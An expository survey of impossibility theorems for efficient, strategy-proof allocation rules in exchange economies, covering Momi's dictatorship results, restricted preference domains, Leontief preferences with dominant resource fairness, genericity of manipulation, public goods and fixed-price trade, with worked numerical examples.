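Momi proved in 2013 that with three traders, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is either dictatorial or of Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's type, so Zhou's conjecture is true in this case.

Most of the proof shows that one trader receives everything whenever all three report the same preference. With identical preferences, efficiency requires each trader's bundle to be a fraction, possibly zero, of the total endowment. Suppose at least two traders receive something when everyone reports a preference R. Momi first shows that at least two must then also receive something when everyone reports some other preference R̃.

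At least two of the three traders receive something in each case, so at least one trader, say trader 1, receives something in both. The rest of the argument follows the proof for rules that always give everyone something. That proof fails if trader 2 or trader 3 receives nothing, so Momi first adjusts the reports slightly so that all three traders receive something.

The proof relies on there being three traders. With four, traders 1 and 2 might share the goods when everyone reports R, and traders 3 and 4 might share them when everyone reports R̃. Then no trader would receive goods in both cases.

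If a rule always gives trader 3 nothing, then for any fixed report by trader 3 it divides the total endowment between traders 1 and 2, and it is still efficient and strategy-proof. By the two-trader theorem, one of them must receive everything, whatever the two of them report. Only a change in trader 3's report can change which one receives it.

In the same article, Momi proved that for any number of traders, every efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rule is dictatorial. Momi again starts with everyone reporting R and supposes that trader 1 receives part of the goods. All the other traders then switch to a monotonic transformation of R. Each switch leaves that trader's own bundle unchanged and, because the rule is non-bossy, everyone else's bundle too. Trader 1's options before and after the switches therefore lie on two different curves through the same point, which leads to a contradiction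 much as before.

One trader must therefore receive everything when everyone reports R. If traders then change their reports one at a time, no trader's new report changes their own bundle, so under a non-bossy rule the same trader still receives everything.

### How a price can determine the whole division

In 2017, Momi extended the result to bossy rules for more than three traders, provided there are at least as many goods as traders. Under this condition, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is alternately dictatorial. The proof restores a feature of two-trader economies, in which one trader's bundle determines the other's.

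It begins with smooth, homothetic preferences. At an efficient division, the traders' shared marginal rates of substitution act as prices, even if the rule doesn't involve a market. With homothetic preferences, these prices determine the proportions in which each trader holds the goods, but not the amounts. Momi calls these proportions the trader's consumption direction. A trader who receives nothing still has a consumption direction, which is the proportions in which it would hold the goods at those prices.

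For example, let there be one unit of each of three goods and three traders with Cobb–Douglas preferences. If all the prices are equal, each trader holds the goods in proportion to its weights:

| | Weights on the three goods | Direction at equal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Trader 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Trader 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

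Each trader's bundle must be a multiple of its direction, and the three bundles must add up to (1, 1, 1). Only the bundles in the last column satisfy both conditions, because the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. One trader's bundle is therefore enough to work out the whole division. It determines the prices, the prices determine everyone's directions, and only one way of scaling those directions makes them add up to the total.

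With fewer goods than traders, the directions cannot be linearly independent. Suppose three traders share one unit each of two goods, and their directions at equal prices are (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). All of the following divisions are efficient at those prices:

| Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.4) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |

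The prices alone no longer determine how much each trader gets. In this example, trader 1's bundle would still determine the other two. If trader 1 gets (0.4, 0.1), the others must share (0.6, 0.9), and the directions of their bundles allow only one split. Momi therefore expected that the proof could also cover economies with exactly one more trader than goods. With two or more extra traders, one trader's bundle no longer determines the rest.

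### From independent directions to a single winner

Suppose the directions are independent and a trader receives some of the goods but not all of them. With two traders, this trader's option set would be the other's indifference curve, turned over. With more traders, Momi cannot determine the option set's exact shape, but proves that near the trader's bundle it is the smooth surface of a strictly convex set, so it has no kinks, flat stretches or dents there.

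This matters because a dent would allow the trader's bundle to jump. The trader could then be indifferent between two separate bundles in the option set, each belonging to a different division of the goods. If everybody were indifferent between the two divisions, averaging them would make some traders better off and nobody worse off, because preferences are strictly convex. That would contradict efficiency, so some other trader must strictly prefer one of the divisions. Momi shows that this leads to a violation of efficiency or strategy-proofness.

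Without jumps, a small change in a trader's report changes its bundle only slightly. Because the directions are independent, the new bundle also determines what everyone else gets. Momi then traces how two traders' reports affect each other's bundles, and finds that no efficient and strategy-proof rule can give both of them part of the goods.

The argument so far covers only lists of reports for which the directions are independent. In general, independence can depend on the prices, which depend on an unknown rule, but with Cobb–Douglas preferences it does not. If the price of the first good doubles, every Cobb–Douglas trader holds half as much of it relative to the other goods. In the example, the directions become (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), (0.1, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6). Halving the first entry in every direction cannot make independent directions dependent, and neither can any other price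 change. These three traders therefore have independent directions whatever prices the rule leads to, so one of them must receive everything.

Momi extends this conclusion to other lists by replacing their preferences with Cobb–Douglas ones. The replacements rely on the fact that, under a strategy-proof rule, a trader who receives part of the goods cannot end up with everything or nothing by changing its own report.

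### More traders than goods

In 2020, Momi removed the limit on the number of traders. The new proof needs only two traders whose bundles determine each other, and the remaining traders can all have the same direction. In the example with two goods, a fourth trader can have the same direction as trader 3, (0.2, 0.8). If trader 1 has (0.4, 0.1), trader 2 must still have (0.5, 0.5), and traders 3 and 4 must share (0.1, 0.4). They can divide it in many ways without affecting the argument about traders 1 and 2.

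The hard part is reaching such a case from an arbitrary list of reports in which at least two traders share the goods. Changing all the other traders' reports to the same preference, one at a time, works only for traders who currently hold something. If a trader with nothing changes its report, it will still have nothing, but the rule may then give everything to one of the others. This would violate neither efficiency nor strategy-proofness, and it would leave no shared division to study.

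Switching a trader can leave another trader with nothing, even when the one who switches holds something. If the proof relied on that other trader, a replacement with its own direction is needed. This means giving a different preference to one of the traders who had already switched, so the number of identical traders does not grow.

Momi solved this problem with partially identical preferences, whose indifference curves coincide within some range of proportions between the goods. For example, they might coincide wherever a trader holds between half and twice as much y as x, but differ elsewhere. Traders with such preferences have the same direction as long as the prices lead them to hold goods within that range. Momi can also alter one trader's preference slightly to give it a different direction, while keeping it identical to the others within a smaller range.

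Momi builds a group of traders with partially identical preferences, at least one of whom receives part of the goods. If a trader outside the group also receives part, that trader can switch to a preference of the same kind and join. If no outsider receives anything, the group has all the goods. Momi then adjusts the preferences of two members so that both receive part of the goods, their directions differ, and the rest of the group shares a third direction.

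These two members' bundles now determine each other, as in the 2017 proof. If outsiders still received nothing after every slight change in the two members' reports, the group would be a complete economy, and the 2017 argument would give a contradiction. So some slight change must give an outsider part of the goods, and this outsider can join the group.

The group grows in this way until it includes every trader. No outsiders are then left to receive anything, which gives the contradiction. So no efficient and strategy-proof rule can divide the goods among two or more traders.

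Momi then extended the theorem from smooth, homothetic preferences to all classical preferences. This step needs its own proof because a rule on the larger domain might divide the goods only when someone reports a preference outside the smaller domain. Suppose a rule did so. A trader who receives part of the goods could switch to a homothetic preference and still receive part. Momi makes such switches one at a time, using the theorem for smaller groups of traders along the way, until all the preferences are smooth and homothetic and at least two traders share the goods. This contradicts the theorem already proved for those preferences.

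### When the designer almost knows the preferences

A designer who knew traders' preferences exactly could choose any efficient division, but even slight uncertainty brings the impossibility back. *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with local preference domains* (Momi 2018) shows this for economies with at least as many goods as traders. In its setting, each trader may report only smooth, homothetic preferences close to a given one. However close they must be, every rule that is efficient and strategy-proof for these preferences always gives everything to one trader.

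Many earlier proofs do not work here because they start with a case in which everyone has the same preference, and the neighbourhoods may not include such a case. The Cobb–Douglas preferences from the 2017 proof may also lie outside them. Momi instead starts from whatever preferences are available and changes them slightly to increase the number of traders whose directions are independent. At each step, he can change only the reports of traders who receive something, for the same reason as in the 2020 proof.

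The neighbourhood around any given preference is small, but it contains many kinds of preferences, including versions of the original with slightly more sharply bent indifference curves. The theorem therefore does not cover a designer who knows that everyone has Cobb–Douglas preferences and is unsure only about the weights.

The result is also less damaging in practice than it seems, because it concerns exact efficiency. Suppose two traders divide one unit of x and one unit of y, and the designer believes that both have Cobb–Douglas weights of 0.5 on each good. The true weights on x are 0.51 for trader 1 and 0.49 for trader 2. Giving each trader (0.5, 0.5) without asking for reports is strategy-proof and gives both a utility of 0.5. If trader 1 then gave trader 2 0.01 of y for 0.01 of x, both utilities would rise to about 0.5001, an improvement of 0.02%. A strategy-proof rule that captured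 such gains in every case would have to give everything to one trader.

### What follows for the earlier theorems

The 2020 theorem implies most of the earlier impossibility results. Because one trader always receives everything under an efficient and strategy-proof rule, such a rule cannot guarantee everyone a minimum bundle, or even a positive one. It also cannot be individually rational if every trader owns some of every good. Momi had already derived these consequences in 2017 for economies with at least as many goods as traders.

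Earlier results left open how often the guarantees fail. The new theorem also shows that they fail for every list of reports and for every trader but one. The agency that distributes food and fuel, for example, gives the entire supply to one household whatever the households report.

Equal treatment also fails, but not for every list of reported preferences. Two traders who report the same preference both receive nothing, and so are treated equally, unless one of them receives everything. When all the traders report the same preference, equal treatment always fails, because one of them must receive everything.

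The theorem for non-bossy rules now has a much shorter proof. One trader always receives everything, and no trader can change its own bundle by changing its report. Under a non-bossy rule, it therefore cannot change anyone else's bundle either, so the winner is the same for all reports. A rule must also be dictatorial if it is continuous, meaning that small changes in reports cause only small changes in bundles. Any smooth, homothetic preference can change gradually into any other, but a trader's bundle cannot change gradually from everything to nothing because no bundle in between is possible. Every efficient, strategy-proof rule that is not dictatorial must therefore sometimes change the winner suddenly, as Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's rule does.

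### How the rule may choose the winner

The theorem leaves open how the winner depends on the reports. Strategy-proofness requires only that a trader's own report not affect whether that trader wins. Any rule that always has a single winner and meets this condition is efficient and strategy-proof. The agency could therefore choose the winning household based on the tastes the other households report, but not on those the winner reports.

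This leaves many possible rules once there are four traders. Suppose the winner depends only on whether each trader reports a preference in class A or class B. Each combination of reports is then a corner of a cube with one dimension per trader, and each corner forms a pair with the corner that differs only in the winner's report. Each way of pairing up all the corners along edges corresponds to exactly one rule. For two traders, the cube is a square with two pairings, which are the two dictatorial rules. For three traders, it is an ordinary cube with nine pairings. Three of these are dictatorial rules, and in the other six, one trader's report decides which of the other two wins. For four traders, there are 272 rules.

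Kato and Ohseto noticed that all the rules known in 2002 had at least one trader whose report never mattered. They suggested that requiring every trader's report to matter in some case might lead to a general impossibility. For three traders it does, because in every efficient and strategy-proof rule at most one trader's report matters. For four traders, the following rule meets the requirement. Trader 4's possible preferences fall into three classes, and its report determines which of the others chooses the winner:

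| Class of trader 4's report | Who chooses the winner | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| First | Trader 3 | Trader 1 or trader 2 |
| Second | Trader 1 | Trader 2 or trader 3 |
| Third | Trader 2 | Trader 1 or trader 3 |

The class of the choosing trader's report determines its choice, as in Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's rule. The choosing trader and trader 4 both receive nothing in that case, so neither can gain by lying. Each of the four reports affects the outcome in some case, but one trader still receives everything.

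## Narrower preferences and typical economies

Several of the proofs so far depend on allowing unusual tastes, such as indifference curves that bend very sharply around a single bundle. A designer who could exclude such tastes would have fewer possible lies to guard against. Hurwicz's theorem also shows only that every rule fails in some case, which might almost never arise. Economists have therefore looked for smaller domains on which the impossibility disappears and tried to work out how common the bad cases are.

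### Four possible preferences are enough

A trader with linear preferences will always swap x for y at the same rate, whatever goods it has, so a single number describes its tastes, namely how many units of y it considers worth one unit of x. Schummer proved that every efficient and strategy-proof rule for two traders with linear preferences is dictatorial. The theorem holds even if each trader has only four possible rates, for example 1/2, 1, 2 and 4.

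Suppose there is one unit of each good. When trader 1 has the higher rate, efficiency requires that trader 1 hold no y or that trader 2 hold no x, since otherwise both could gain from a swap. At any such division, raising trader 1's rate or lowering trader 2's is a monotonic transformation, so neither change affects the division. The rule must therefore choose the same division, A, whenever trader 1 has the higher rate. By the same argument, it chooses a single division, B, whenever trader 2 has the higher rate.

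Now suppose both traders have a rate of 1. Either of them could bring about A or B by reporting a different rate, so each trader must get at least as much value from reporting honestly as from A and B. But when the rates are equal, the values of the two bundles add up to the same total, so neither trader can do better than in A unless the other does worse. Both traders must therefore find A and B equally good. The same is true when both have a rate of 2. If two bundles differ and are equally good at a rate of 1, the one with more x is better at a rate of 2. So A and B must be the same division, and the only divisions that are efficient in both cases give everything to one trader.

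With only the rates 1/2, 1 and 2, this argument fails, because 1 is the only rate with another on each side of it. For this case, Schummer gives a rule under which trader 1 gets all the x and trader 2 all the y whenever that is efficient, and otherwise they get the reverse. The rule is efficient and strategy-proof, and neither trader is a dictator. If trader 1 starts with all the x and trader 2 with all the y, the rule is also individually rational, since it in effect offers them a complete swap at a price of one. All three of Hurwicz's conditions can therefore hold together, but only if the designer can exclude every other rate.

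### Other familiar preferences

Cho and Thomson (2023) proved in *Strategy-proofness in private good economies with linear preferences* that, for larger groups with linear preferences, no efficient and strategy-proof rule satisfies equal treatment. They had hoped that such a narrow domain would allow some positive results.

Other theorems cover preferences that economists use in applied work:

| Possible preferences | Traders | Extra conditions | Conclusion | Shown by |
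|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homothetic | 2 | none | dictatorial | Schummer |
| Linear | 2 | none | dictatorial | Schummer |
| Linear | any number | equal treatment | no such rule | Cho and Thomson |
| Cobb–Douglas | 2 | none | dictatorial | Hashimoto |
| CES | 2 | none | dictatorial | Ju |
| Expected utility, with private beliefs about risks | 2 | none | dictatorial | Ju |
| Discounted utility over time, without saving | 2 | none | dictatorial | Ju |
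| Quasi-linear | 2 | none | dictatorial | Goswami and colleagues |
| Quasi-linear | 3 or more | non-bossy and continuous | dictatorial | Goswami and colleagues |

Every rule in the table is efficient and strategy-proof. For smooth, homothetic preferences and any number of traders, Momi's 2020 theorem shows that one trader always receives everything.

The Cobb–Douglas result covers a case that Momi's theorem about almost-known preferences does not, in which the designer is unsure only about the traders' weights. No Cobb–Douglas indifference curve is a more sharply bent version of another, so the proof cannot bend a curve as before. But it can still use the result that neither trader's report affects the other's welfare.

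Suppose both traders have a weight of 0.5 on x and each gets (0.5, 0.5), for a utility of 0.5. If trader 1's weight changes to 0.8, trader 2 must still get a utility of 0.5, and the earlier calculation gave trader 1 about 0.55. By symmetry, trader 2 also gets about 0.55 when its weight is 0.8 and trader 1's weight is 0.5. Each trader's utility depends only on its own weight, so when both weights are 0.8, both traders must get about 0.55. No efficient division allows this, because with equal weights the efficient divisions lie on the diagonal of the Edgeworth box, where the two utilities add up to 1.

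With two goods, CES (constant elasticity of substitution) preferences have utilities of the form (axᵏ + byᵏ)^(1/k), where k is below 1. Cobb–Douglas utilities are the limiting case as k approaches zero. The earlier examples √x + √y and xy/(x + y) both represent CES preferences, with k equal to 1/2 and −1 respectively. Ju's proof for this domain does not need kinked indifference curves.

Ju also considers goods that differ only in when or under what conditions people receive them. Two farmers might divide their future harvests in advance, treating grain in a wet year and grain in a dry year as separate goods. A farmer who thinks a dry year is likely should get more of the dry-year grain. The efficient division therefore depends on what the farmers believe, and the only efficient rules that give them no reason to lie about their beliefs are dictatorial. The theorem holds even if the designer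 knows each farmer's exact attitude to risk and only their beliefs are private. It also holds if the designer knows that their beliefs are close together.

The results for consumption over time are similar. A person might value consumption next year at a fraction δ of consumption now, and only δ is private information. An impatient person should consume earlier and a patient one later, but no strategy-proof rule achieves this efficiently without a dictator. When utility is linear in consumption, Schummer's theorem already covers two periods. It does not cover three or more, because its proof needs people who value several of the goods equally, and with discounting people value consumption in each period less than in the one before. Ju assumes that nobody can store goods from one period to the next.

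### A proof from auction theory

Preferences are quasi-linear if one good works like money, as y does in the utilities θ√x + y from the theorem on minimum guarantees. Goswami and colleagues use the same utilities, again with one unit of each good, to prove their dictatorship theorem. They can't use the usual method, which relies on monotonic transformations. The marginal rate of substitution is θ/(2√x), so any change in θ changes the slope of the indifference curve at every bundle that contains some x, and no preference in the domain is a monotonic transformation of another at such a bundle. They instead use a result that Roger Myerson proved for auctions in 1981.

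Hold trader 2's report fixed, and let x(θ) and y(θ) be the amounts trader 1 gets by reporting θ. If the report is honest, its utility is

U(θ) = θ√x(θ) + y(θ).

A trader with a different value θ′ could also report θ. It would get the same bundle, which is worth U(θ) + (θ′ − θ)√x(θ) to it. Strategy-proofness therefore requires

U(θ′) ≥ U(θ) + (θ′ − θ)√x(θ).

The same inequality holds with θ and θ′ exchanged. As θ′ approaches θ, the two inequalities together imply that U increases at the rate √x(θ). The amount of x a trader receives for each report therefore determines the amount of y, apart from a constant that depends only on trader 2's report. Auction theorists call this revenue equivalence, because it implies that auctions that award the goods in the same way raise the same revenue, up to a constant.

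When both traders hold some y, efficiency gives trader 1 a fraction θ₁²/(θ₁² + θ₂²) of the x. Adding up the increases in utility as trader 1's value rises then gives

U₁ = S + h₁(θ₂), where S = √(θ₁² + θ₂²).

S is the total value that the two traders get from x, and h₁ depends only on trader 2's report. In the same way, U₂ = S + h₂(θ₁). But the two utilities must also add up to S + 1, the value of the x plus the single unit of y. Combining these equations gives

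S = 1 − h₁(θ₂) − h₂(θ₁).

But the earlier example with values of 0.3 and 0.4 showed that S cannot be split into separate terms for θ₁ and θ₂. So no efficient and strategy-proof rule can give both traders some y throughout any range of values, however narrow.

That leaves divisions in which one trader has no y. Suppose both traders have a value of 1, and the rule gives trader 1 the bundle (0.2, 0) and trader 2 the bundle (0.8, 1). Trader 1 would be willing to give up about 1.12 units of y per unit of x, and trader 2 would accept half as much. But trader 1 has no y to give up, so the division is efficient.

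Suppose trader 1's value falls while trader 2's stays at 1. A strategy-proof rule can give trader 1 less x at a lower value only if it also gives trader 1 more y. An efficient rule gives no y to a trader who has less than the usual fraction of x. That fraction is 0.5 when trader 1's value is 1, and it falls to 0.2 when the value is 0.5. Trader 1 must therefore keep the bundle (0.2, 0) until its value falls to 0.5.

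At values slightly below 0.5, trader 1 would sell some x for less than trader 2 would pay, so efficiency requires that trader 1 get some y. Trader 1 can't get all the y, because it would then report the lower value when its true value was 0.5. So both traders hold some y. Goswami and colleagues show that both still hold some y when trader 2's value also varies within a small range, but the previous step ruled that out.

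A trader with less than the usual fraction of x must therefore have nothing. The other trader then has everything and must also have everything in every other case, as in the earlier proofs.

The same reasoning covers economies with more than two goods. If traders value all the goods except y symmetrically, efficiency requires each trader to hold those goods in the proportions of the total endowment, so the goods can be treated as a single good. With three or more traders, Goswami and colleagues need the rule to be non-bossy and, for these preferences, continuous. They conjectured that one trader would still always receive everything without these conditions. Momi's 2020 theorem does not settle the conjecture, because a result for all classical preferences need not hold on a smaller domain.

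### When the designer does not need the reports

The last proof lowered trader 1's value below 0.5. Suppose the designer knows that both values lie between 0.5 and 1. Then a rule can always give trader 1 (0.2, 0) and trader 2 (0.8, 1). Even at the lowest value, 0.5, trader 1 would not give up x for less than about 0.56 units of y per unit, and trader 2 would not give more than that even at the highest value, 1. The division is therefore efficient in every case. The rule is also strategy-proof, because the reports do not affect the division, and neither trader is a dictator.

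Goswami and colleagues generalize this example. For two traders, their theorem requires values that can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero.

Ju found a similar exception for the farmers. Suppose the total harvest is the same in wet and dry years, and both farmers agree with the designer on how likely each kind of year is. Then it is always efficient to give each farmer half of the harvest in both kinds of year. Neither farmer bears any risk, so they have no reason to exchange wet-year grain for dry-year grain, however strongly either dislikes risk. The exception disappears if the total harvest varies with the weather, because the farmer who minds risk less should then bear more of it.

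In both examples the designer knows enough to choose an efficient division before anyone reports anything. If the traders already owned those bundles, they would have nothing to gain from trade.

### Goods wanted in fixed proportions

Leontief preferences are a more useful exception. A trader who has them wants goods in fixed proportions, like flour and eggs in a recipe. Each indifference curve is L-shaped, with its corner where the goods are in those proportions. These preferences are not classical, because more of one good alone does not make the trader better off.

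Nicolò showed in 2004 that fixed-price trade between two people who each want two goods in fixed proportions is both strategy-proof and efficient. Suppose trader 1 owns one unit of x, trader 2 owns one unit of y, and the price is one unit of y per unit of x. Trader 1 wants three times as much x as y, so they would like to swap 0.25 units and end with 0.75 units of x and 0.25 of y. Trader 2 wants equal amounts, so they would like to swap 0.5 units. The rule carries out the smaller swap, which leaves trader 2 with 0.25 units of x and 0.75 of y.

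As before, neither trader can gain by lying. The rule leaves no gains from trade here, though it usually would with classical preferences. Trader 2 has 0.5 units of y that it can't use and would trade for a little more x. But trader 1 already has the goods in the right proportions, so no amount of extra y would make up for losing some x. The rule is also individually rational, so it satisfies all three of Hurwicz's conditions.

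When indifference curves are L-shaped, efficiency does not require traders to have a common marginal rate of substitution, so the impossibility proofs do not apply. A trader at the corner of such a curve rejects any further exchange of one good for the other, at any price. A fixed price can therefore lead to an efficient division without equaling any trader's marginal rate of substitution.

Leontief preferences can arise in computing, where a program may need processors and memory in nearly fixed proportions. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences* (2026) uses them to model a web platform that shares graphics processors, cores and memory among its services. In 2011, Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness, a rule for such systems.

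In their example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Each of A's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource, meaning the one it needs the largest share of. B's dominant resource is processors, because each of its tasks takes 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory.

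The rule increases both users' shares of their dominant resources together until some resource runs out. User A can run 3 tasks on 3 processors and 12 GB, and user B can run 2 tasks on 6 processors and 2 GB. Each then has two thirds of its dominant resource. All 9 processors are in use, so neither user can run more tasks unless the other runs fewer, and neither can use the remaining 4 GB.

The table gives the results of two possible lies by user A, assuming that users can run fractions of tasks:

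| What A claims to need per task | Both users' dominant shares | What A receives | Tasks A can really run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 4 GB (honest) | 0.67 | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 0.50 | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 8 GB | 0.80 | 1.8 processors, 14.4 GB | 1.8 |

No other lie helps A either. If a lie leaves the common share at two thirds or lower, A gets at most two thirds of every resource, so it has at most 12 GB of memory, enough for only 3 tasks. If a lie raises the common share above two thirds, B gets more than 6 processors, which leaves A with fewer than 3 processors and so fewer than 3 tasks.

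The same argument works for any number of users and resources, provided that every task needs some of every resource. If a user's lie lowers the common share, that user gets less of its true dominant resource. If the lie raises the common share, all the other users get more of everything, including whichever resource would have run out under honest reporting, so less of that resource is left for the liar.

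Each user also does at least as well as under an equal split, which would give each of them 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for 2.25 of A's tasks or 1.5 of B's. *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands* (2021) calls this property "sharing incentives", another name for the equal division lower bound. With n users, the rule can always give each user 1/n of their dominant resource, because nobody then takes more than 1/n of any resource. An equal split cannot give anyone a larger dominant share.

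The exception depends on the proportions being exactly fixed. If a program can save memory by using more processor time, its user no longer has Leontief preferences. When there are at least as many goods as traders, Momi's theorem about almost-known preferences applies to smooth preferences however close they are to fixed proportions, so perfect efficiency again means giving everything to one user. But when the proportions are nearly fixed, a rule designed for fixed proportions should waste little, because users have little to gain from substituting one resource for another.

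### How common the failures are

The uniform rule avoids the conflict when there is a single good of which people can have too much, but most exchange economies have several goods and some substitution between them. For these economies, one can require strategy-proofness and ask how often a rule is inefficient, or require efficiency and ask how often someone can gain by lying. There are infinitely many possible economies, so the answers use mathematical notions of a large set.

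Hurwicz and Walker proved that a continuous, strategy-proof rule is inefficient on an open and dense set of economies, unless the participants fall into groups with no conflicting interests. Because the set is dense, even if such a rule is efficient in one economy, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can make it inefficient. The rule also stays inefficient after any small enough change, because the set is open.

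For example, when two Cobb–Douglas traders trade at a fixed price of 1, trader 1 wants to sell 1 − a units of x and trader 2 wants to buy b units, where a and b are their weights on x. The outcome is efficient only if these amounts are equal, which requires a + b = 1. This holds when both weights are 0.5 but fails if one of them rises to 0.51. In the square of possible weight pairs, the efficient pairs form a diagonal line, and the other pairs form an open and dense set.

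A dictatorial rule is continuous, strategy-proof and always efficient, so the theorem needs a setting that excludes it. Walker's earlier result (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, assumes transferable utility, meaning that participants can pass value to one another in a good like money. Schummer explains that models of this type usually let people hold negative amounts of money. A dictator would then want to take an infinite amount from everyone else, so no dictatorial rule exists.

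Tierney studied efficient and individually rational rules in a model where traders with quasi-linear preferences exchange one good for money. The main result, in the 2019 version of the article, covers economies in which a competitive equilibrium would leave every trader with some money, and those on the boundary of this region. Among them, the economies in which someone can gain by lying form a dense set. The earlier version adds that this remains true if all preferences are smooth and strictly convex.

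A dense set can be small. For example, the fractions are dense among the numbers from 0 to 1, but a number chosen at random from that interval has probability zero of being a fraction. Tierney therefore also proves that the manipulable economies are generic, under a technical condition that excludes only very irregular rules.

Generic is a stricter requirement than dense. A set is nowhere dense if every neighbourhood contains a smaller neighbourhood that avoids the set, as a line in a square does. A set is generic if a sequence of nowhere dense sets covers everything outside it. The fractions are dense but not generic. Each fraction is a nowhere dense set by itself, and one can list them all in a sequence, so the numbers that are not fractions form a generic set.

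A trader can manipulate any of these rules with one of two kinds of lie. If an efficient rule does not maximize the total value that traders get from the good, some trader has no money left and less of the good than in a competitive equilibrium. This trader can report nearly linear preferences under which its endowment appears better than its allocation. Individual rationality then forces the rule to offer more, much as in the proof of Hurwicz's theorem. If the rule does maximize total value, the money payments cannot always balance, as in auction theory, and a very small lie can be enough to manipulate the rule.

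The result does not extend to economies in which some trader spends all its money in a competitive equilibrium. For nearly all of these economies, Tierney constructs an efficient and individually rational rule that nobody can manipulate when true preferences are close to the given ones. The construction may need several copies of each trader, and it assumes that everyone gains from trade in the original equilibrium.

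The rule keeps the price at its equilibrium level in the original economy. Traders with money left over buy or sell as much as they want at this price, and have no reason to lie because their reports don't change it. After a small change in preferences, their purchases may no longer equal their sales. The traders without money make up the difference by taking slightly more or less of the good. The allocation remains efficient because these traders still value another unit at more than the price but have no money to buy it. The leftover money goes to the traders who already have some, in a way that does not reward lying.

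How much this exception matters depends on the market. Economists often use quasi-linear preferences to model the market for a good that takes up a small part of people's spending, so nobody runs out of money. Tierney considers the result completely negative for such markets.

Neither "dense" nor "generic" measures how likely a failure is. For example, each fraction between 0 and 1 can be covered with an open interval, with lengths that add up to less than 0.01. Together the intervals form an open and dense set, but a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has less than a 1% chance of falling in it. Repeating this with total lengths that shrink toward zero, and keeping only the numbers covered every time, produces a generic set with probability zero. Tierney uses these notions because the space of all preferences has infinitely many dimensions and no natural probability distribution.

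They also don't measure how much a trader gains from lying, how much value an inefficient rule wastes, or whether people lie when they can. Tierney cites a study of Finnish government bond auctions by Keloharju and colleagues (2005), where the bidding did not fit the hypothesis that bidders were exploiting their market power.

### Public goods and production

The theorems of Walker and of Hurwicz and Walker also cover public goods, which everyone can use at once. Suppose a street lamp costs 10 and two neighbours value it at 7 and 6. The lamp is worth building because its total value is 13. A rule can make honest reporting each neighbour's best choice by charging them the lowest value they could have reported and still had the lamp built. The first neighbour then pays 4 and the second pays 3, which leaves 3 of the cost unpaid. Higher charges could cover the cost here, but Walker's result implies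 that no strategy-proof scheme is fully efficient in every case.

Public goods make manipulation harder to avoid. Tierney reports that Beviá and Corchón showed in 1995 that when people with quasi-linear preferences pay for a public good, efficient and individually rational rules are manipulable on a dense subset of all economies. These economies have no counterpart to the region where traders without money absorb the imbalances.

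Schummer studies a public good made from a private one. Two people with linear preferences have one unit of the private good between them, and each unit used produces one unit of the public good. If each values a unit of the public good at 0.6 units of the private one, producing it uses 1 unit of the private good and brings a total benefit worth 1.2, so an efficient rule never leaves both of them with some of the private good. But every efficient and strategy-proof rule is again dictatorial. A dictator with this preference keeps the whole unit, while one who values the public good at more than 1 turns all of it into the public good. Schummer extends the result to several public goods, and to convex preferences when there is only one public good.

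Production of private goods can remove the conflict. Suppose a machine turns x into y, or y into x, one for one and without limit. Trader 1 owns a unit of x and has utility 2√x + √y, and trader 2 owns a unit of y and has utility √x + √y. Without the machine, trade at a fixed price of 1 stopped at 0.2 units because trader 1 wanted no more. With it, trader 1 still ends with (0.8, 0.2), but trader 2 can exchange 0.5 units and reach (0.5, 0.5). The machine turns the 0.3 units of y that trader 1 does not take into x.

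Both traders now have a marginal rate of substitution of 1, the same as the machine's rate, so the result is efficient. Neither trader can change the rate by lying, and neither ends up worse off than if they had kept their endowment. The rule satisfies all three of Hurwicz's conditions because the technology sets the price. Ju mentions a 1999 paper by Maniquet and Sprumont on efficient and strategy-proof rules for economies with linear production. If the machine's rate fell as it converted more, the price would again depend on the traders' reports, and a trader could gain by misreporting how much they wanted.

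## Strategy-proof trade at fixed prices

Linear production removed the conflict because the technology set the price and no report could change it. Without production, a designer can fix the price before the traders report their preferences. If nobody has to trade more than they want, the resulting rule is strategy-proof and individually rational, but it is not efficient.

### One best point on a price line

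In the earlier fixed-price example, trader 1 owns the only unit of x and trader 2 owns the only unit of y. They swap one for one until one of them wants to stop. If they swap t units, trader 1 ends with (1 − t, t) and trader 2 with (t, 1 − t). As t changes, each trader's bundle moves along a straight line, called a price line.

Strictly convex preferences are single-peaked along this line, meaning there is one best amount and other amounts get worse the further they are from it on either side. To see why, let t* be the best amount, t′ any other amount, and t an amount between them. The bundle at t is a mixture of the bundles at t* and t′, so strict convexity makes it better than the worse of the two, the bundle at t′.

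Suppose the traders have Cobb–Douglas weights on x of 0.8 and 0.5. Their utilities from different swaps are:

| Amount swapped | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 (weight 0.8) | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Trader 2 (weight 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Trader 1's peak is 0.2 and trader 2's is 0.5, so they swap 0.2 units and end with (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Neither trader can gain by lying, because trader 1 already trades its favourite amount and trader 2's report can only reduce the swap, which would leave trader 2 further from its peak.

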